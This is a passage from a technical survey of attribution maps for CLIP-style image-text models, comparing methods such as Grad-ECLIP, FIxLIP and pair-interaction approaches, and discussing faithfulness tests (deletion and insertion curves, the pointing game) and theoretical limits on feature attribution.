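| CLIP trained on LAION | 49.4 | 71.1 | 38.2 | 54.6 |

The attribution method and the object sizes did not change, so the improvement must come from the models. In one picture, the original LAION model gave a surfboard a negative value for the word "surfboard", while the retrained model identified it clearly. But retraining produces a different model, so its maps don't explain the original model's scores.

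### Colours, positions and negation

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to test words that describe objects instead of naming them. They compared its maps for phrases such as "red object" and "left object" with the outlines of the correct objects in 50 computer-generated pictures of simple solids. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the map and the outline have the same pattern.

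| Kind of word | Similarity to the correct outline |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.58 |
| Size | 0.46 |
| Position | 0.28 |

Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the map fitted. The Grad-ECLIP map is probably faithful to the model rather than missing the effect of "left", because a test without maps suggests that the word has little effect on CLIP. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines captions before and after a single change, such as "in front of" to "behind". Compared with an unordered list of the caption's words, CLIP's text encoder kept nearly all the information about colour but lost much of the information about position.

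Zhao and colleagues also studied how CLIP combines words. For 60 COCO photographs, they compared the map for a phrase such as "young horse" with combinations of the maps for "young" and "horse". When an adjective and a noun both fitted the picture, adding their maps gave an average similarity of 0.975 to the phrase's map, multiplying them gave 0.787, and taking the higher value at each point gave 0.962. The evidence for addition over taking the higher value is therefore slight. The similarity can also be high because the noun dominates both maps.

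Wrong adjectives matter more in practice. When the picture contained a horse but no white one, the map for "white horse" still highlighted the horse, and the phrase scored about as well as "horse" alone. The map therefore shows only that the noun fits. A user who wants to check the colour can compare the scores for "white horse" and "brown horse".

If CLIP mostly adds up the words in a caption, word order should have little effect on the map. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" would get nearly the same map. Negation should cause trouble too, since the map for "a street with no cars" may well highlight any cars in the picture. This is a prediction, not a measured result, and CLIP may not ignore negation entirely, since Moeller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Quantmeyer and colleagues that located where CLIP's text encoder processes negation. A user can test a particular caption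 by removing the "no" and checking whether the score and the map change.

Abstract words have less influence than concrete ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average importance of the 1,000 most common words in a set of COCO captions, scaling the most important word in each caption to 1. Published human ratings of how concrete each word is accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in these averages. They found no clear relationship between importance and word frequency, and conclude that frequency isn't the cause. But they had to count words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, because CLIP's training text isn't public, and image captions may use words at quite different rates.

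### Rephrasing the caption

A class label has one fixed vector, but a user can describe the same thing in many ways, and each wording has its own embedding. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that a different template or a synonym for an attribute moves the embedding only slightly. Another name for the category can move it more.

Even a small change in a caption's embedding can change where a model finds an object. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) compares the image regions selected for six descriptions of people. The embeddings of "a person" and "a human" have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the two descriptions led to different regions in 17 per cent of images. For "people" and "a pedestrian", with a cosine similarity of 0.84, the figure was 39 per cent. Across all the pairs, text similarity explained only 34 per cent of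 the variation in disagreement.

The embeddings of "a person" and "a human" are still some distance apart at a cosine of 0.94. Scaled to length one, they are $\sqrt{2-2(0.94)} = 0.35$ apart, compared with 0.91 for two ImageNet class names at the average cosine of 0.59. Switching between the two captions therefore moves the embedding more than a third as far as switching between two typical classes. Selecting a single region also exaggerates the effect of this rewording, because a tiny change in scores can change which region comes first. A full map might change much less.

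Search results show a similar pattern. *PRSM* (2025) reports that the consistency of CLIP's top 100 results was about 0.89 when only the opening words of a query changed, but 0.63 to 0.74 when the wording of attributes changed. Some of the change in results from rewording attributes is legitimate, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

A caption can also be ambiguous. *From What to How* lists "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and compound names such as "Egyptian cat" among the causes of CLIP's failures. CLIP with text labels did worse on these than classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. If a map for "crane" marks a machine when the user meant the bird, the map and the model may both be right, and a more specific caption may solve the problem.

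One possible remedy is averaging over several wordings. *MADPromptS* (2025), which uses CLIP to detect manipulated face photographs, finds that combining sets of prompts gives maps with features from all of them. However, *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* reports that averaging made its results worse, because it favoured regions that suited every prompt moderately well over regions that fitted a specific description. Showing the maps for three or four wordings side by side avoids this problem and lets the user see how much the maps differ.

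Another approach is to retrain the model. *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (2023) adds a training loss that penalizes differences between the maps for a caption and its paraphrase. This may make the model more consistent, but it doesn't make explanations of the original model more reliable.

### Long descriptions

A paragraph may mention a dozen things, and a single map has to combine them all. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) presents maps from five image-text models for four photographs with detailed descriptions. The maps show how strongly the match score responds to a small change in each pixel. All five models responded to many parts of each picture, including lettering, windows and fences, not just one main object.

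This is the hoped-for result, but it is weak evidence about the effect of caption length. Ghazanfari and colleagues did not make maps for short captions of the same photographs, and pixel gradients are often scattered for short captions too. They also took the absolute value of each gradient, so their maps don't show which regions raised the score and which lowered it. If long descriptions do draw on many regions, each region will account for less of the variation in the score, so random-mask methods will need more masks.

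The end of a long description may not affect the map at all. The descriptions in this test come from a collection that averages more than 100 words per description, and CLIP cuts off text after 77 tokens. Even within that limit, later words can have little influence. Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained the text encoder of BLIP, another image-text model, on either short captions or paragraphs. On the same collection, the caption-trained versions stopped improving at search after 40 to 60 tokens, and some got worse with more text. The paragraph-trained versions kept improving up to 128 tokens, the longest text tested.

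Sentence order also matters. According to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), both CLIP and Long-CLIP, a version that accepts longer texts, favour words near the beginning. Moving the opening summary sentence later lowered Long-CLIP's search performance by 9.7 per cent. A map for a long description may therefore mostly explain its first sentence and still be faithful to the model. Making a separate map for each sentence can cover every part of the description, but each map explains the score of its own sentence rather than that of the whole text.

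### Finding the wrong word

Negative values can help find errors in a caption. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2025) adapts the attention-times-gradient method of Chefer and colleagues to do this, applying it to CLIP's text encoder. The adapted method keeps the negative products that the original sets to zero. It also averages the last three layers instead of multiplying layers together, because the product of two negative values would be positive. A word's value is the average over its tokens, and the word counts as wrong if that value is sufficiently negative.

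The table shows, for a large CLIP model, how often the lowest-valued word or phrase was a real error. ALOHa, an earlier method, combines an object detector with a language model and also uses correct captions of the same picture.

| Test captions | Nam and colleagues (%) | ALOHa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions with one object swapped | 83.6 | 40.0 |
| The same, with a wider range of objects | 71.6 | 45.2 |
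| Captions written by AI models, with errors marked by people | 34.8 | 20.3 |

The method is also about 44 times faster than ALOHa. But these tests assume that the caption contains an error. The method always marks a word as wrong, even in an accurate caption, and in one such case it marked the full stop.

A harder test used 955 generated images and the prompts people had written for them, and the method had to decide how many words were wrong, if any. With a lenient threshold, it found 52 per cent of the wrong words, but only 37 per cent of the words it marked were wrong. With a stricter threshold, it found 23 per cent of the wrong words, and about half of the words it marked were wrong.

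It worked best on nouns, scoring 0.39 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.30 on verbs, 0.26 on adjectives, 0.18 on prepositions and 0.13 on numbers. This fits the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found for position words. If CLIP's score barely changes in response to "two" or "behind", a faithful map can't show that the word is wrong, so the lack of a negative value is poor evidence that a word is right.

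Nam and colleagues also tried the most direct alternative, deleting each word in turn and picking the one whose removal raised the match score most. This method found the swapped object in 56.6 per cent of the captions with the wider range of objects, against 71.6 per cent for their own method. Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical caption, which may change the score for unrelated reasons. Still, the gradient values located errors better than the measured changes in the score did, so finding wrong words doesn't show that a map accurately measures each word's effect on the score.

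## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Researchers call a map faithful if it matches what the model uses, and they say it localises well if it matches where people see the object. A faithful map can localise badly when the model relies on something other than the object. For example, if CLIP matches "snowboard" to the snow, a faithful map marks the snow and fails a localisation test. A map that outlines the snowboard would pass the test, but it would mislead the user about what CLIP used. Zhao and colleagues measure both properties and state that localisation is not a measure of faithfulness.

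### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves, which Lin and colleagues used to test COCOA, measure how faithful a map is to the model. The deletion curve shows the score after each step of hiding regions in the order the map ranks them, and the insertion curve shows the score after each step of restoring them in that order to a fully hidden image. The usual summary is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, where a higher value indicates a more faithful map.

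The invented photograph of a dog on a lawn scores 0.27 when whole, 0.27 with only the dog visible, 0.22 with only the grass visible and 0.15 with both hidden. The table rescales these scores so that the whole picture counts as 100 per cent and the picture with both hidden as 0.

| Order | Deletion curve (%) | Insertion curve (%) | Deletion area | Insertion area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
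| Dog first | 100, 58, 0 | 0, 100, 100 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Grass first | 100, 100, 0 | 0, 58, 100 | 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.21 |

Reversing the order in which parts of the image are deleted or inserted swaps the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, because deleting the dog first produces the same pictures as inserting the grass first. The difference between the two areas therefore averages zero over random orders, provided that the curves cover the whole image.

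For a classifier, the curve can plot the probability of a class, which lies between 0 and 1, or the share of images still labeled correctly. A match score has no fixed scale and no correct answer. In the deletion tests of Moeller and colleagues, deleting in random order gives an area under the curve of 20.5 for OpenAI's CLIP and 85.0 for a LAION model further trained on COCO. Raw areas are therefore useful for comparing methods on one model, but not for comparing models.

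Baniecki and colleagues rescale each curve as in the example above. Their curves can fall below 0 per cent because some partly hidden inputs score lower than fully hidden ones. Rescaling also magnifies small fluctuations when the original pair scores barely higher than the blank one. Baniecki and colleagues tested CLIP on the 1,000 COCO pairs with the highest scores, which mostly avoids this problem but leaves weak matches untested.

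Zhao and colleagues add alternative names, captions or images so that each test has a correct answer. On ImageNet, they record how often CLIP still picks the right name out of 1,000. On COCO, they record how often a search with the caption still finds its image, or a search with the image still finds its caption. The result then also depends on the alternatives' scores, so these tests favour maps made with a foil over Grad-ECLIP's maps.

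That may be why orthogonal semantic projection did well in a similar test. Bilgiç and colleagues made the maps with the projected caption embedding but classified the partly blurred images with the original embeddings. The maps therefore explain a slightly different number from the one used in the test, but the difference between insertion and deletion still stayed the same or improved. Attention times gradient in the last layer gained the most, at 2.01 points.

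### The pointing game

Localisation tests need an annotated object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its strongest value falls inside the object's box or outline, and its accuracy is the share of hits. A single patch decides the result, so the rest of the map could be pure noise. The energy version uses the whole map by computing the share of positive values that fall inside the object $B$:

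$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}\max(0,\phi_i)}{\sum_{i}\max(0,\phi_i)}$$

Neither version works for a whole caption, because nobody has annotated the region that "a dog is playing with frisbee" should cover. Zhao and colleagues use class names instead. Moeller and colleagues keep the full caption but test one noun at a time, which requires a method that links words to regions. They include only objects that appear once in the picture, cover more than one patch and are named in the caption. Verbs, colours and relations between objects go untested, although they are much of what makes a caption different from a label.

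Pointing scores also depend on the quality of both the method and the model. Using the same method on COCO, Moeller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 79.0 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP and 52.3 per cent for MetaCLIP. That gap is larger than the one between their method and the closest competing method on OpenAI's model.

### Grad-ECLIP against earlier methods

Zhao and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and on a COCO validation set, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. For the pointing game, they used 12,419 ImageNet images with outlined objects. MaskCLIP compares the value vectors from the last attention layer with the text. The deletion and insertion figures below are average top-1 accuracies.

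| Method | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet difference | COCO image search difference | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.890 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | −0.037 | 0.576 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.404 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.471 |
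| Information bottleneck | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.069 | 0.185 |

Grad-ECLIP leads in every column, but its lead is smaller on captions than on class names. When the task was to find the right caption for an image, MaskCLIP did slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on deletion (0.152 against 0.155), but the difference was not statistically significant. CLIP Surgery drops from second place on ImageNet to fifth on COCO.

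A random order would normally have a negative difference in this test, so the negative differences don't necessarily mean that a method is worse than random. Each step changed 0.5 per cent of the pixels and the test stopped after 100 steps, so deletion covers only pictures that are at least half visible and insertion only pictures that are at most half visible. CLIP recognises the fuller pictures more easily, which favours a higher score for deletion than for insertion.

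CLIP Surgery matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions miss the most important pixels. These nearly uniform values help when the test is how well a map fills the object's outline, where CLIP Surgery's average overlap was 0.347 and Grad-ECLIP's was 0.287. A user could reasonably choose CLIP Surgery for outlining objects and Grad-ECLIP for explaining a score.

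The maps over words were tested by deleting or restoring one word at a time for five steps. In searches for the right caption, the difference was 0.077 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.022 for attention times gradient.

A study with 34 participants also tested whether the maps help people predict which of two captions CLIP will score higher for an image. Each person judged five images without maps and then five with them. Accuracy was 67.6 per cent without maps and 80.0 per cent with them, but some of the gain could come from practice, since the order was the same for everyone. The reported p-value of 0.032 also corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.066.

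### Pair methods on COCO and Flickr30k

Moeller and colleagues compared their gradient-based pair values with other ways of linking words to image regions, on about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k. Interaction-CAM is a simplified version of their method that uses one gradient step instead of 50. The table shows pointing accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP.

| Method | COCO (%) | Flickr30k (%) |
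|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Patch and word similarity, second-to-last layer | 38.1 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Patch and word similarity, output layer | 21.4 | 23.3 |

The same method scores highest on the energy version, with a median of 72.3 per cent on COCO against 38.6 for Interaction-CAM. This is good evidence that the extra gradient steps help, but weaker evidence that the method is the best available, because the comparison leaves out Grad-ECLIP and FIxLIP and uses a reimplementation of InteractionLIME.

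They also ran deletion and insertion tests in which they changed one input and left the other whole. For image patches and OpenAI's CLIP, their method had a deletion area of 16.3 and an insertion area of 24.4, compared with 20.5 for both when the order was random. Interaction-CAM (21.0 and 20.5) and InteractionLIME (20.3 and 20.6) were close to random. Comparing patches with words at the output layer was worse than random, at 24.0 and 16.2, which fits the earlier finding that such maps favour the background. On words, InteractionLIME was about as good as their method, and slightly better on the LAION model.

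### Recognising several objects at once

Baniecki and colleagues designed a pointing game for pairs. They joined four ImageNet photographs into one picture, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and wrote a caption naming one to four of them. Each word should have positive values with its own photograph and negative values with the other three. For word $k$, let $P_k^{\text{in}}$ be the total of the positive values on its own photograph and $N_k^{\text{out}}$ the total size of the negative values on the others. The recognition score is

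$$R = \frac{\sum_k \left(P_k^{\text{in}} + N_k^{\text{out}}\right)}{\text{total size of all the values}}$$

They averaged it over 500 composite pictures. The results for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version were:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
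| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The fall to 0.28 follows almost entirely from the format of the maps. If every word in the caption shares one map without negative values, each value counts as correct for at most one word. With $K$ words, the score therefore can't exceed $1/K$, which is 0.50 for two words, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. Grad-ECLIP's scores are close to these limits. The small excess at four words may arise because a 7 × 7 grid of patches doesn't divide evenly into four photographs.

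*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) provides direct evidence for this reading. It turns any ordinary method into a pair method by making maps for many versions of the caption, each with some words hidden, and measuring how much each word changes each patch's value. On MetaCLIP 2 with four objects, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25 before this conversion and 0.80 after it. The gradients contained the information about which word goes with which object, but a single map could not show it.

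Chance performance on this score can also be higher than the 0.25 that Baniecki and colleagues give for a random baseline. Their figure is right if all the values are positive, since a quarter of the picture belongs to each word. If the signs are random, half of all the values count as correct and the average score is 0.5. A table with the same negative value everywhere would score 0.75, even though it contains no information about where the objects are. With four objects, the pair methods still beat this, scoring 0.81 to 0.92, but by much less than they beat 0.25.

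### Why two tests disagree

Moeller and colleagues' method leads the recognition test with two or more objects. In the deletion and insertion test that Baniecki and colleagues ran on COCO, however, it did poorly and FIxLIP did best. This test hides words and patches together. For each number $k$, software searches for the $k$ words and patches that the explanation predicts will score highest, and for the $k$ that it predicts will score lowest. The measure adds up the differences between their actual scores:

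$$\sum_k \left[\nu(M_{\max,k}) - \nu(M_{\min,k})\right]$$

where $\nu(M)$ is the match score with only the set $M$ visible. For an ordinary map, this reduces to the usual insertion and deletion curves.

Baniecki and colleagues think the other method fails because it assigns values only to pairs of a word and a patch, not to single words, single patches, or pairs of two words or two patches. The missing terms matter when regions can replace one another. Suppose two patches of a dog each have a value of 0.05 with the word "dog", but either patch alone is enough for the match. These values predict a loss of 0.05 when the first patch is removed, but the real loss is zero. FIxLIP can represent this redundancy with a negative value for the pair of patches. Removing such terms from FIxLIP and repeating the test would show how much they contribute to its lead.

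This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two deletion tests probably matters too. Moeller and colleagues' method outperformed the other methods on images when the caption stayed whole. That test only required ranking patches against each other, while the joint test also requires ranking patches against words. Comparing patches with words is even less natural for Grad-ECLIP, which makes its image map from one layer and its word map from eight, so the two sets of values may not be on the same scale.

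Each test seems to give some advantage to the method its designers built. FIxLIP chooses its values to predict the scores of masked inputs, and the joint test also measures scores of masked inputs, with the same grey patches and the same way of hiding words. Baniecki and colleagues also compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores over 1,000 random masks, and methods that don't fit masked scores reach only about 0.5. The recognition test uses only values between words and patches, which are all that Moeller and colleagues' method produces.

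The quality of FIxLIP's fit also affects the result. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) repeats the joint test with a different estimator, ProxySHAP, and 1,000 to 100,000 model calls, far fewer than in the original. ProxySHAP did better than FIxLIP's regression on both versions of CLIP tested. A low score in this test can therefore mean either that a method explained the wrong quantity or that it estimated the right one badly.

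This kind of advantage is fair if the test matches the user's question. FIxLIP is the better choice for someone who wants to know what happens when both words and patches are removed, and either pair method works for someone who wants to know which object goes with which word. For an ordinary map of one caption, a fairer comparison would keep the caption whole, convert every method's output to one value per patch, and hide patches with a fill that none of the methods used.

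### Distance Explainer's checks

Meijer and Bos ran three quantitative checks on Distance Explainer, all on image pairs and ImageNet classifiers. The first was a deletion test on a photograph of a bee, with a fly as the reference. They deleted pixels from the photograph in three orders: most fly-like first, least fly-like first, and at random. Deleting the least fly-like pixels first greatly reduced the distance between the two images, as it should. Deleting the most fly-like pixels first had little more effect than deleting pixels at random. Meijer and Bos explain that the classifier was already confident that the image showed a bee, so losing a few fly-like features made little difference. For this pair, the test supports the map's negative values but not its positive ones.

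The second check, average sensitivity, measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The test added random noise to the photograph 20 times and used the same 500 masks each time, so the result excludes variation between random seeds. Average sensitivity was 0.06 for the bee and the fly and 0.04 for two bees; typical values lie between 0 and 1. Low sensitivity is desirable, but a method that ignored the image and always produced the same map would score zero.

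The third check guards against that kind of method. Meijer and Bos shuffled the weights of VGG16, a classifier with 16 layers of learned weights, and measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after. If a map depends on what the model learned, the correlation should fall to around zero. Shuffling layers cumulatively from the last to the first gave correlations between −0.27 and 0.28, and shuffling from the first to the last gave correlations between −0.18 and 0.30. For unrelated maps with 64 independent cells, most correlations would lie within about 0.25 of zero, so these results are close to what we would hope for.

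Shuffling one layer at a time gave less consistent results. The correlation was about 0.1 for each of the first three layers, but 0.92 for the fourth and between 0.32 and 0.67 for most of the others. The maps clearly depend on the trained network as a whole, but some of their structure remains when only one layer is shuffled.

Meijer and Bos check their caption maps only by visual inspection. Readers can't infer the missing test results from those for image pairs, because the caption maps came from a different model. The deletion test would apply directly to captions, with the match score replacing the distance between images. The other two tests would need a version for the text side. A researcher could shuffle the text encoder's weights while leaving the image encoder unchanged, and the map should lose its connection to the caption. For the sensitivity test, small changes in wording could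 replace noise.

### What attributions cannot establish

Better test results would not remove a more basic limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(b)]$$

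With a linear method, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if one feature changed a little. A user who ignores the attribution and guesses "rise" with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ when the output rises and $1-q$ when it falls, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total across all models in a moderately rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size. The same limit applies to judging whether the output responds to the feature at all.

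A photograph with a single region, a dog, shows why. As the dog fades in from plain grey to its real appearance, the score goes from 0.15 to 0.27, so completeness requires the dog's value to be 0.12. The score might rise steadily in one model, while in another it might reach 0.30 when the dog is 80 per cent visible and then fall back to 0.27. Making the dog slightly fainter lowers the score in the first model and raises it in the second, but the attribution is 0.12 in both. A value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a region either, because the score could rise and then fall back as the region fades in.

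The theorem concerns guarantees, so a method could still be right about most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance and found similar failures in a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Simple gradients were often more reliable for small changes because they don't depend on a distant baseline.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that assigning a separate value to each feature fails even on very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues have a related result, but they assume models that can be complicated. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for values assigned to groups of features, which gives some support for treating a whole object as one region.

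The limit applies most directly to Shapley maps, but it also bears on Moeller and colleagues' method, which extends integrated gradients. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-ECLIP and Distance Explainer because they aren't complete, but that is no evidence that they are any better for answering such questions. The 0.12 still correctly describes the change from a grey patch to a dog, but using it to predict some other change is a mistake.

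Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to learn whether the dog's colour affects the score, a researcher can recolour the dog in 50 ways and compare the 50 new scores with the original score.
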